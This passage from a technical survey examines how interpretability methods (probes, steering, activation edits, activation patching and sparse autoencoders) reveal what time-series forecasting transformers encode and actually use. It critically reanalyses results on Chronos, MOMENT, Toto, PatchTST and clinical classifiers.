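Switching attention off raised the error by 16% and 13%, while giving all patches equal weight raised it by only about 2%. Timer therefore needs to combine information from different patches, but which patches get the most weight hardly matters on these datasets. Removing attention had inconsistent effects on Lag-Llama, another foundation model. Its CRPS rose from 0.015 to 0.059 on exchange rates but changed little or improved on several other datasets. Bao and colleagues also found, by ablating layers, that foundation models differ greatly in how much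 they rely on their FFNs.

An engineer can test whether a patch transformer trained on one city's demand needs attention by retraining it without attention. If the error stays about the same over several random starts, the network without attention is the better one to deploy and explain, because it has no attention heads to analyze and combines information from different patches only in the output layer.

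## What layers encode and what forecasts use

Linear probes on PatchTST showed that its FFNs make a patch's variance readable, but did not show whether the forecast uses it. The same question applies to foundation models, whose layers researchers have probed for trends, cycles and other properties of a series. To test whether a forecast depends on such a property, they have either added a direction to a layer's activations (steering) or changed the property in the input and measured how the forecast responds.

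### Where properties become readable

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, probed MOMENT-Large, a 24-layer model that learned by filling in masked patches. They generated constant series, rising and falling lines, and sine waves. For every layer and patch they trained a linear probe to tell two of these patterns apart, and then measured how well the activations separate them:

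separation = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations for the two patterns, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances. Averages of 0 and 4 with variances of 1 give a separation of 8. Wiliński and colleagues rescaled the results to between 0 and 1, so their maps show where separation is greatest but not how great it is. They also grouped the series by the probe's prediction instead of the true pattern, which makes the groups look better separated than they are whenever the probe makes mistakes.

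Rising and falling lines were easiest to tell apart at the first and last patches, probably partly because the lines themselves differ most at their ends and cross in the middle. Separating constant series from sine waves required the whole series. Wiliński and colleagues found no particular place where MOMENT distinguishes amplitudes, perhaps because it normalises its input.

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, used probes to predict numbers, such as a trend's slope, from each layer of Chronos and MOMENT. They used seven synthetic patterns: a straight trend, a sudden change in level, a sudden change in variance, a random walk with drift, an autoregressive series (in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value, plus noise), a sum of sine waves, and a sine wave with an unevenly stretched time axis.

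Probes predicted most of these properties about as well from the second layer as from any later one. The exception was the change in variance, for which probes kept improving with depth. Errors were highest for the sum of waves and the stretched wave, but mean squared error depends on the units and range of the predicted property, so comparing layers is safer than comparing patterns.

Neighbouring layers often encode nearly the same thing. Wiliński and colleagues compared the layers of MOMENT-Large using CKA, the similarity measure also used in the concept bottlenecks, and found three blocks of similar layers. They removed all but the first and last layer of each block, 14 of the 24 layers in total. The MSE for filling gaps in electricity data rose from 0.250 to 0.819, so MOMENT relied on layers that looked redundant, as did the forecasters that Qiu and colleagues shortened. After fine-tuning,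 however, the shortened model forecast ETTh1 about as well as the full one (0.388 against 0.385).

### Two patterns in one series

Pandey and colleagues also combined patterns, for example by adding two series, and their results seem to conflict. Probes trained on single patterns did worse on the combined series, which they attribute to interference between the patterns. But when they added Chronos's activation vectors for two single patterns, the sum closely matched its vector for the combined series, with a cosine similarity near 1 in most layers. The main exception was a sum of waves combined with a change in level, where the two vectors were much farther apart.

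A cosine near 1 does not guarantee that both patterns survive. Suppose all activation vectors share a large component that has nothing to do with the pattern:

| Series | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| Trend | (10, 1, 0) |
| Wave | (10, 0, 1) |
| Trend and wave combined | (10, 0, 0) |

The first two vectors add up to (20, 1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the third, even though the third contains neither pattern. Subtracting the average vector first would make the comparison more informative.

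A probe trained on single patterns may fail on combined ones because they differ from its training data, even if a new probe could still find the information. The probes' failure therefore does not prove interference either. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, trained new probes on series containing two sine waves. Most of the information survived, at least for this combination. The second wave lowered the score for the first wave's frequency by at most 0.033 in six of nine foundation models and by up to 0.126 in the other three, on a scale where 1 is about as good as the data allow.

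### What the input already reveals

A probe may succeed only because the property it predicts is easy to read from the series itself. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, tested this with Toto and a benchmark of computer system measurements, such as request latency and disk usage. They trained linear probes on Toto's activations to predict four labels. For comparison, they trained four other models directly on the raw series and probed two damaged versions of Toto, one with random weights and one with its layers shuffled.

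The scores are F1 scores from 0 to 1, averaged over the classes and over five random splits of the data. The last column comes from probes trained on shuffled labels, so it shows what chance would give:

| Label | Toto | Best model on raw series | Random weights | Shuffled layers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval (short or medium) | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.567 | 0.486 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.420 | 0.321 |
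| Domain, such as databases | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.394 | 0.317 |
| Number of variables | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.428 | 0.217 |

In the comparisons for the last three labels, Toto has a small advantage for the type of measurement, none for the domain, and a large disadvantage for the number of variables. Without the comparisons, all three would look about equally well encoded. For the number of variables, the neural networks trained on the raw series could count the input channels, whereas the probe used activations averaged over all variables.

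The sampling interval is the clearest success, but even here the raw series may contain all the information. The models trained on the raw data had only 500 series, while Toto had already been pretrained. The result means that Toto makes the sampling interval easier to read than these models could make it with so little data.

### Steering a forecast

Steering tests whether later layers respond to a direction in the activations. Wiliński and colleagues ran a model on many constant series and many sine waves, took the median activations for each group at every layer and token, and subtracted one from the other:

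S(l) = median for sine waves − median for constant series

They then gave the model a new constant series and added the difference at every layer:

H(l) → H(l) + λS(l)

The number λ sets the strength. If an activation has a median of 2 for constant series and 6 for waves, setting λ to 0.5 adds 2 to it.

Without steering, MOMENT and Chronos continued or reconstructed the constant series as a constant. Steering towards periodicity produced waves, steering towards rising lines produced a trend, and an equal mix of the two directions produced a wave with a trend. Reversing the sign of λ reverses the effect. This supports the idea that trend and periodicity correspond to directions that can be added, although the evidence is mostly example plots.

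Steering a single token was not enough, perhaps because a wave requires different changes at different times. The strength also had to suit the model. MOMENT worked with a strength of 1, while Chronos needed about 0.1. Wiliński and colleagues warn that strengths above 2 can push activations outside their normal range and make the output meaningless.

They also steered 30 recordings of normal heartbeats towards abnormal ones, which changed a classifier's label from normal to abnormal for all 30. This is a weak test if the classifier works on MOMENT's activations, as it seems to, because the steering vector is defined as the difference between the two groups' activations. Steering by the same amount in random directions would show how easily the classifier's labels change.

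Steering can also improve forecasts. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SteerCast*, ran fine-tuned forecasters on training data and calculated how the activations differ when the model reads the true continuation of a series instead of its own forecast:

correction = H(history + true continuation) − H(history + forecast)

For a new series, SteerCast finds similar histories in the training data, averages their corrections and adds the result to the activations at every forecast step. This lowered the average MSE of TimesFM on all ten datasets, with the largest drop on daily births in the United States, from 0.667 to 0.538. The effect on Timer-XL was less consistent, and its error rose slightly on two datasets. The corrections contain information about past errors that the original forecaster did not have, so the improvement shows that later layers can use such information, but does not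 show that they normally receive it.

### Changing the probe's reading but not the forecast

Mavani and colleagues tested whether an intervention that changes a probe's output also changes Toto's forecast to match. They chose burstiness, the largest deviation from the series' usual level in the next 64 time steps, relative to its normal variation. They blended the last-layer activations of a calm series with those of either a series about to have a large burst or a randomly chosen series.

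The series with the burst raised the probe's reading more than the random series did for 65.5% of the targets, but the forecasts did not show the same effect. The burst produced the burstier forecast for 48% of the targets with a 25% blend, and for only 39% with complete replacement. MOMENT gave a similar result with a different measure of the forecast.

This is weak evidence that forecasters ignore properties they encode well, because Toto barely encodes future burstiness. The probe explained about 11% of its variance, no more than a probe using six simple statistics of the input, and in MOMENT it explained less than 2%. The measure of the forecast is also weak because Mavani and colleagues took the median of 16 sampled forecasts, which can remove bursts that occur at different times in different samples. A better test would use properties that probes can read almost perfectly.

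### One changed parameter

Yang and colleagues built such a test from series that follow a known law, such as a straight line or a damped oscillation. They generate a history and its future, then generate both again with one parameter changed, such as the slope. Everything else stays the same, including the random noise, so any difference between the two futures comes from that parameter. The model forecasts from each history, and its forecasts should differ in the same way the two futures do.

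Suppose the slope increases by 0.1 per step, and the forecast covers four steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the true future | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| The same, minus its average | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Change in the forecast | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| The same, minus its average | −0.075 | −0.025 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

If rₜ is the centred change in the future and qₜ the centred change in the forecast, then

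response = Σₜ qₜrₜ / Σₜ rₜ²

In the example, the response is 0.025/0.05, or 0.5, so the forecast became steeper by half as much as it should have. A response of 0 means the forecast did not change in the expected shape, and a negative response means it changed in the opposite way.

Even an excellent forecaster cannot always reach a response of 1, since a short, noisy history leaves the parameter uncertain. Yang and colleagues therefore divide the response by that of a reference forecaster, which is given the law and details such as the noise level. In series that drift back to an average, the reference forecaster reached only 0.76, so a model with a response of 0.38 would score 0.5. They similarly define a parameter's accessibility to a probe as the correlation between the probe's estimate and the true value, divided by the correlation that an estimator given the same information as the reference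 forecaster achieves.

They applied both measures to nine foundation models and seven laws with one parameter each, which gives 63 pairs of model and parameter. Accessibility was above 0.95 in 42 of them, but the median response over all 63 was only 0.46. Of the 42 highly accessible parameters, 20 had a response below 0.5 and five had a negative one. The slope of a trend gives the sharpest contrast:

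| Model | Accessibility of the slope | Response to the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Toto | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |

When the history rose more steeply, the forecasts of Time-MoE, TTM-R2 and Timer-XL became less steep. Yang and colleagues also gave these models ordinary noisy lines instead of pairs of histories, and the forecasts again sloped the wrong way. By contrast, TimesFM 3's forecasts responded best to changes in slope, although its slope was the hardest to read with a probe. TimesFM 3 processes trends in a separate pathway, so the information that shapes its forecast is largely missing from the activations that the probe reads. A forecast can therefore depend on a property even when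 a probe fails to detect it.

The slope's high accessibility is unremarkable in itself, because a slope is a weighted sum of past values and a linear probe can read it just as well from the raw series. The decay rate of a damped oscillation is a better example of something the network makes readable. A linear probe gets almost nothing about the decay rate from the raw series, but its accessibility was at least 0.93 in every model. The response still ranged from 0.04 in Moirai to 1.15 in Sundial.

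Accessibility does help predict the response when it varies between models. The models whose activations revealed the frequency of a wave most clearly tended to respond most to a change in frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Frequency was the least accessible parameter overall (0.49 to 0.80), which fits the difficulties Pandey and colleagues had with waves. But those test series ranged from a fraction of a cycle to about 100 cycles. When Yang and colleagues used single waves with two to eight cycles, accessibility was at least 0.98 in all nine models, so the difficulty depends heavily on the range of frequencies.

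### How serious the gap is

The response measures only the shape of the change, because centring removes any change in the average level. In the four-step example, the same formula without centring gives 0.93 instead of 0.5, since the forecast moved up by nearly the right amount. Removing centring also raised the median response for the real models, from 0.42 to 0.84, in a version of the measure that gives more weight to large changes and makes no correction for the reference forecaster. A model that scores poorly here may still suit a user who needs tomorrow's average demand, but it may not suit one who needs to know whether demand will keep growing.

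The reference forecaster also has an advantage because it knows which law produced the series. A real forecaster has to consider that a steady rise might flatten out. If half of such rises continue and half stop, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error has half the slope, so the response is 0.5 even if the network uses the slope well. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the reference as a comparison, not an upper limit. The possibility that a rise will stop could explain many of the weak responses, but a reversed response would make sense only if rises usually turned into falls.

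A more realistic test used measured series with added trends and waves. When the added trend was as large as the normal variation of the series, the response was −0.62 on ETTh1, 0.89 on electricity data and 0.71 on weather data. Whether these models continue a trend therefore depends on the series, and an engineer would have to test them on series like their own.

### Editing the hidden state

A weak response could mean that later layers are unable to turn the activations into the right forecast, or that changing the history does not change the activations in the way those layers need. Yang and colleagues distinguish between these by calculating an edit to the activations that should produce the right change. They start from the Jacobian J, a table of how much each forecast step changes when each activation increases slightly. They then look for a small edit v for which Jv is close to the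 desired change r:

v = the edit that minimises |Jv − r|² + penalty × |v|²

The following toy network shows what such an edit can reveal. One of its layers has two activations. The first, h₁, always equals the slope of the history. The second, h₂, stays at 0 whatever the history is, and the later layers compute

forecast slope = 2h₂

A probe can recover the history's slope perfectly from h₁, but the forecast is always flat. The Jacobian of the forecast slope with respect to the activations is (0, 2), so the smallest edit that should raise the forecast slope by 1 is (0, 0.5), and this edit raises it by exactly 1. Making the history steeper by 1 changes the activations by (1, 0), which doesn't change the forecast.

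In the real models, Yang and colleagues found a layer where the edits worked for all 63 pairs. The median response was 1.00, and the typical error was only 6% of the desired change. For some parameters, they had to apply a fraction of the edit and scale up the result, because the Jacobian is accurate only for small changes. These results show that the later layers can produce the right forecast from suitable activations. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because the edit could use thousands of activations to control 16 forecast steps.

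Yang and colleagues then compared the edits with the changes in activations caused by changing the history. The median cosine similarity was 0.028, and 99.6% of the change caused by the history (measured by squared length) lay in directions that do not affect the forecast, at least according to the Jacobian. They conclude that changing the input moves the activations along a different path from the one required.

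These two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. With 16 forecast steps, at most 16 of the 1,536 or more independent directions can affect the forecast, to a first approximation, so even a random change would have at least 99% of its squared length in directions without effect. The cosine is low even for a natural change that produces the full response, if the activations also change in other ways. In the toy network, a change of (10, 0.5) produces the full response but has a cosine of only 0.05 with the edit (0, 0.5). The response that the Jacobian predicts from the natural changes is better evidence. Its median was 0.28, so the part of the natural change that affects the forecast is too small or has the wrong shape.

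### Predicting the edit

Calculating an edit requires the true futures, because r is computed from them. Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether the activations contain enough information to predict the edit. They first looked for a small set of directions that covers the edits for many different inputs, and a median of 16 directions kept 90% of the response. They then used a linear model to predict from the unedited activations how far to move along each direction.

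With predicted coordinates, the median response was 0.58. A control that moved every input in the same average direction, by the same distance as that input's calculated edit, gave 0.23. The predicted edits did better than the control for 56 of the 63 pairs. The activations therefore contain some of the information needed to correct the forecast, but the edits had a median error of 68% of the desired change.

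Another control suggests that the compactness of the edits mostly reflects how the network can be edited, not how it represents slope, frequency and so on. Yang and colleagues shuffled the desired changes, so that each input got the change belonging to a different input, and calculated the edits again. The edits needed the same number of directions in 51 of the 63 pairs, and the correct changes gave a clearly more compact set in only six. If the Jacobian were identical for all inputs, the edits would fit into 16 directions whatever the desired changes were, because there are only 16 forecast steps.

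A smaller comparison of 16 pairs also included a direction derived from the probe. Moving the activations in that direction produced a median response of 0.03, compared with 0.59 for the predicted edits, so the direction that best reveals a parameter is evidently different from the one that changes the forecast.

### Why successful steering does not show use

Yang and colleagues call their edits causal only in the sense that changing the activations changes the forecast, and they stress that the model may not naturally use these directions. The toy network is an extreme case, because adding 0.5 to h₂ gives complete control over the forecast slope, but no history changes h₂. A network uses a direction only if ordinary inputs move the activations along it and that movement affects the forecast.

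The steering vectors of Wiliński and colleagues come closer to meeting these conditions, because they are differences between activations that real runs produced. In the toy network such a vector would be (1, 0), and steering with it would fail. But a successful vector contains everything that differs between the two groups of series, and Wiliński and colleagues added theirs at every layer. Near the output, the vector may be little more than the difference between a finished wave and a finished constant, so adding it there would produce a wave however the network normally makes one. Chronos, for example, could forecast real waves by copying an earlier cycle and still respond to steering.

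Activation patching offers a more direct test. The experimenter runs the network on two histories, A and B, that differ only in slope, and resets B's activations to their values in A along one direction u, a vector of length 1:

h_B → h_B − [u · (h_B − h_A)] u

Everything else about B stays the same. If the forecast for B then loses much of its extra slope, the network was using that direction to carry the slope. In the toy network, resetting either h₁ or h₂ doesn't change the forecast, although a probe succeeds with h₁ and steering succeeds with h₂.

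## Splitting activations into learned features

To reset an activation along one direction, an experimenter has to know which direction to test. Probes and steering vectors only give directions for properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns many directions from the activations themselves. Researchers call these directions features and treat each one as a component.

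### Why single neurons may be poor components

A neuron, meaning one entry of an activation vector, would be a simpler component. But neurons are often polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes for language models. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

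h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where h is the activation vector, the f's are the feature directions, and m is much larger than the number of dimensions. Most of the strengths aⱼ are zero at any one time.

Suppose a demand forecaster has two neurons and has to represent holidays, heat waves and meter faults. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are equally far apart. A later layer reads each feature by multiplying the activation vector by that feature's direction:

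| Present in the input | Activation | Holiday reading | Heat wave reading | Fault reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Heat wave | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Holiday and heat wave | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the layer ignores negative readings, it gets the right answer whenever only one feature is present. When two features are present, each halves the other's reading, and when all three are present, their readings cancel completely, so superposition works only for features that rarely occur together. The first neuron responds to all three features, so ablating it would affect all of them, and its score would not apply to any single feature.

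### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the saved activations of a frozen model. It computes a strength zⱼ for each of m features and rebuilds the activation from them:

z = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + b

The vectors d₁ to dₘ are the learned directions, and researchers often call the full set a dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

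|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises the use of features. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could rebuild the activations in infinitely many ways. For example, the heat wave activation (−0.5, 0.87) is one unit of the heat wave direction, which has a penalty of λ. It is also 0.5 units of (−1, 0) plus 0.87 units of (0, 1), which has a penalty of 1.37λ, so training favours the first description. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

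The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If the correct strength is 1, minimising (1 − z)² + λz gives z = 1 − λ/2. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

Both versions assume that most of the network's features are absent at any given time step. This assumption may suit holidays and meter faults better than the level of demand or the time of day, which have some value at every step. A sparse dictionary might split the daily cycle into many features, each covering a few hours, even if the network represents the cycle as a single circle.

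### Labelling and removing a feature

After training, each feature is identified only by a number. To label one, researchers usually look at the inputs that activate it most, or correlate its activation with known properties of the inputs. A label is therefore a hypothesis about what the feature responds to.

To ablate feature j, the experimenter sets zⱼ to zero, rebuilds the activation and lets the model continue from there. This makes two changes at once, because the rebuilt activation differs from the original even with every feature in place. If E(h) is the forecast error with the original activation, then

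E(ĥ without j) − E(h) = [E(ĥ) − E(h)] + [E(ĥ without j) − E(ĥ)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the reconstruction error, which is the same for every feature, so only the second bracket measures what feature j contributes. The experimenter can also subtract zⱼdⱼ from the original activation, which preserves everything the autoencoder failed to capture.

### 392 ablations in Chronos

*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) trained TopK autoencoders on activations from Chronos-T5-Large, a version of Chronos with 710 million parameters, 24 encoder blocks and 24 decoder blocks. The activations came from six points: the residual stream after encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23 and decoder blocks 11 and 23, and the cross-attention output in decoder block 11. Blocks are numbered from 0, so block 23 is the last. The activations have 1,024 dimensions, and each autoencoder had 8,192 features, of which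 up to 64 could be active for any token.

Mishra labelled the features using artificial series with known trends, cycles, level shifts, frequencies and noise. Each feature got the label of the property it correlated with most, or none if all the correlations were weak. Of the 49,152 features, 82.8% got no label. The last encoder block had the most labels, with seasonality the most common (1,439 features). In the middle block, 1,024 features got the label for an upward level shift.

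The ablations used electricity transformer data and covered only the encoder. Mishra removed features one at a time, then removed them together in growing groups. The groups started with a single feature, so the fifth column below gives the error with one feature missing:

| Encoder block | Features tested | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise in CRPS | CRPS without one feature | CRPS without all tested features |
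|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 | 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 | 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| 23, larger sample | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 | 3.58 |

All 392 single ablations raised the error. Mishra concludes that Chronos uses every tested feature, that the most important ones are in the middle of the encoder, and that the model relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising cycles.

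### How much of the error comes from the reconstruction

The larger sample at the last block casts doubt on the first conclusion. Removing any one of the 200 features raised the CRPS by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, yet removing all 200 raised it no more than removing one. The simplest explanation is that nearly all of the increase comes from replacing the activations with their reconstruction, which every ablation does once.

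This is an inference, because Mishra measured every rise in error from the original model and does not report the error of the reconstruction with all features in place. The same pattern could arise if the 200 features worked like the product ab, where removing any part destroys the whole output. That is unlikely, because at most 64 of the 8,192 features are active for a token, so most of the removed features were already at zero most of the time.

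If the inference is right, the intact model has a CRPS of about 1.2 (3.59 − 2.37), and the reconstruction roughly triples it. Even a feature that never activates would then appear to raise the error by 2.37, so it would mean very little that all 392 effects were positive.

It would also change the meaning of another result. In the smaller sample, removing 64 features from the last block lowered the CRPS from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that these features help on other kinds of data and harm forecasts on this one. But 2.73 is still more than twice the estimated error of the intact model, and the improvement disappeared in the larger sample.

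The evidence from the middle block is stronger. Even if reconstruction causes most of the median rise of 1.26, a similar contribution would leave about 37 of the largest rise unexplained. Removing features together also raised the error about tenfold in the middle block but had no such effect in the last block. The exact sizes are uncertain because these tests used 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts for each. In the last block, the largest effect fell from 11.65 to 2.44 when Mishra used 1,024 stretches and eight samples.

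In the middle block, removing one feature also did more damage than removing all 64 at once, apparently including that one. This can happen when features offset each other. If one feature adds 50 to an entry of the stream and another subtracts 45, the entry is normally 5. Removing the second feature raises it to 50, but removing both only lowers it to 0. Some of the largest effects may therefore measure how far an ablation pushes the stream out of its normal range, which is a general problem with zero ablation.

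A large effect in the stream after block 11 also doesn't show that block 11 itself is important, because the stream contains the output of every earlier block. Mishra's result is therefore compatible with Bao and colleagues' finding that removing a middle layer harms Chronos less than removing its first or last.

### What the labels add

The claim about abrupt changes combines the labels with the ablations, but Mishra gives no label for feature 4616, whose ablation had the largest effect. The middle block also has 1,024 features for upward level shifts and fewer than 10 for downward ones, although a layer that detects changes should respond to both. The upward-shift features may instead respond to high values, since the series stays high after an upward shift.

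Most of the unlabelled encoder features were probably dead features, which hardly ever activate. In the three encoder blocks, 4.8%, 23.3% and 54.0% of the features were active, and 4.9%, 25.8% and 59.8% got a label. The autoencoders used far fewer than 8,192 directions, and the correlation method found a label for most of those they did use, though these percentages don't measure whether the labels are correct.

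### Measuring from the reconstruction

*TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) avoids the reconstruction problem by comparing the forecast after each ablation with the forecast from the full reconstruction. In PatchTST on ETTh1, reconstruction alone changed the forecast by about 0.5% of its variance with the paper's own autoencoder and 1.1% with a TopK autoencoder. The change was small partly because sparsity was weak, with around 230 to 270 features active for each patch. PatchTST often has no more than 128 dimensions, in which case the "sparse" description would contain more numbers than the original activations.

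They also chose features that closely tracked a property such as slope, and paired each with a control feature that was active about as often but tracked the property less well. For features shared between variables, removing the chosen ones moved the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing the controls. For features tied to one variable, the ratio was 3.0 on ETTh1 but only 1.1 and 1.3 on two other datasets. The pairs were not matched for how strongly the features were active, so the chosen features may have had larger effects simply because they were more strongly active.

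### A small transformer with little to find

In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Mishra. He trained single-layer PatchTST models on eight standard datasets, and on most of them the models forecast about as well as the published three-layer versions. He then trained autoencoders on the activations inside the FFN, just after its nonlinear function. Their dictionaries had 0.5, 1 or 4 times as many features as the activation vector has entries.

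If the FFN stored many features in superposition, a larger dictionary should separate more of them and preserve the forecast better. Yıldırım replaced the activations with their reconstructions, and the MSE changed by −1.0% to +3.3%. Results for the smallest and largest dictionaries differed by only 0.214% on average. He also multiplied the ten most active features by five, which changed the forecasts by an average of 0.031 on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

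Here the loss of accuracy from reconstruction is known and small, but that leaves little room for a larger dictionary to do better, and in some settings the FFN itself hardly affects the forecasts. When Yıldırım replaced the FFN activations with zeros, in an appendix, the error rose in 28 of 32 settings, and the median change across all 32 was an increase of 6.8%. For the longest forecasts on ETTm2 the error rose by just 0.2%, so no choice of dictionary could have made much difference there.

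The electricity data provide a better test. For 96-step forecasts, replacing the FFN activations with zeros raised the error by 131%, while replacing them with reconstructions raised it by 3.3% with the smallest dictionary and 2.9% with the largest. Either a few directions carry almost all of the FFN's contribution to the forecast, or most of that contribution is constant. The traffic data suggest that the constant part matters. For 336-step forecasts, the smallest dictionary had an average of 0.3 active features per patch, so at least 70% of patches had none and got the same reconstructed vector. Even so, the error rose by only 3.0%, compared with 12.3% for zeros. Mean ablation, which replaces the activations with their average, would show how much of the FFN's effect comes from a constant.

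These results support Yıldırım's title insofar as good forecasts on these benchmarks do not seem to need many overlapping features in the FFN. They are weaker evidence that the FFN contains no such features, because the larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, even though this did not improve the forecasts.

The size of amplification's effect also depends on the dataset. On ETTh1, amplification shifted 96-step forecasts by 0.022, about 5% of the model's mean absolute error. The largest shift, 0.061 on the electricity data, was almost a quarter of the model's error. The paper doesn't report the shift for random directions of the same size, so it is hard to say whether either shift is small for a change of this kind.

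### Why the two studies differ

Mishra and Yıldırım studied very different networks and intervened in different ways:

| | Mishra | Yıldırım |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 48 layers, 1,024 dimensions | 1 layer, 16 to 128 dimensions |
| Training data | Many series from different fields | One dataset per network |
| Location | Mostly the residual stream | Inside the FFN |
| Dictionary | 8,192 features, at most 64 active | 16 to 1,024 features, about 0.3 to 10 active on average |
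| Intervention | Set one feature to zero | Multiply the top ten by five |

The location of the change alone could explain much of the difference. A change to the residual stream affects everything that earlier layers pass on, while a change inside the FFN affects only one of the terms added to that stream.

Training data may also matter. A network that forecasts many kinds of series has more to represent than one trained on a single dataset, and most of its features would be irrelevant to any given series, which is when superposition works. But Mishra did not vary the dictionary size, so the Chronos experiments do not test for superposition. A fair comparison would place autoencoders at the same points in both models and measure the effect of each ablation relative to the reconstruction.

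Other studies of foundation models have found features that appear meaningful. Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs to Chronos-2 in *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* and found sparse features that match coherent temporal patterns. They present this result as a first step. In *TimeSAE*, a similar study of MOMENT, the reconstruction captured 79% of the variance, and steering single features shifted the forecasts in proportion to the steering strength. This proportionality is weak evidence that a feature is meaningful, because a small change along almost any direction in a smooth network has a proportional effect. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) also use the name TimeSAE, for a different method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so its features are not components of the model.

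### Features that last over time

A standard SAE processes each token separately, so a feature can switch on and off between neighbouring patches that look almost the same. Liu and Xie added a penalty for such changes and made it strongest when the patches are most alike.

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, build time into the features themselves. They studied classifiers that predict outcomes such as death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care records with over 130 variables. Each of their 1,280 features contributes to the reconstruction as follows:

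contribution at time t for variable v = a(t) × window(t) × w(v) × p

Here a(t) is the feature's strength, w(v) is its weight on each variable (zero for most variables), and p is its direction. The window combines up to four bell curves of the form exp(−(t − μ)² / (2σ²)), with centres μ and widths σ computed for each patient. A feature might cover blood pressure and the dose of a drug that raises it, between hours 10 and 20. A separate network selects the features that matter most for a patient's prediction.

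To test these selections, Yeo and colleagues converted them into scores for individual measurements and replaced the highest-scoring measurements with nearby values from the same patient. For four of five classifiers, this changed the predictions more than replacing the measurements that other attribution methods scored highest. For the fifth, integrated gradients did much better (0.067 against 0.016), apparently because that classifier's activations mix the variables too thoroughly. Yeo and colleagues also found that removing the features themselves in order of importance harmed the predictions more than removing them in random order. Mishra's study lacks this random-order control.

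A language model wrote the labels, and four clinicians rated 30 of them for plausibility, with average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. But plausible labels aren't evidence that the classifier uses these concepts. The features are readable partly because training rewards each one for staying within one body system, such as the kidneys or the heart. Without the windows and this grouping, the measure of how well features keep to one system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%, but the scores in the replacement test hardly changed, so the classifier's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the more readable features.

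The features were moderately stable when Yeo and colleagues repeated the training. Matching features had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 and shared 77% of their variables. An explanation that refers to a feature by its number therefore applies only to one trained dictionary, just as an explanation that referred to "cell 4" applied only to one trained LSTM.

### Features from untrained networks

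An SAE can also find features that look meaningful in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other examples activated the feature. In the largest models, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random networks. Replacing the inputs with noise lowered the scores almost to chance, so the readable features seem to come from structure in the text that even a random network preserves.

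The features did differ in complexity, though the standard scores did not reflect this. Features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the autoencoder instead of the network. They kept some of the autoencoder's parts at or near their random starting values and trained the rest on a language model's activations. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of precise edits to the model's knowledge, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

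They also made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. TopK, the type Mishra used, recovered 43%. A similar reconstruction score, such as the 79% for MOMENT, therefore doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found the network's own features. Rare features are the most likely to be missing, and in a demand forecaster those could include holidays and meter faults.

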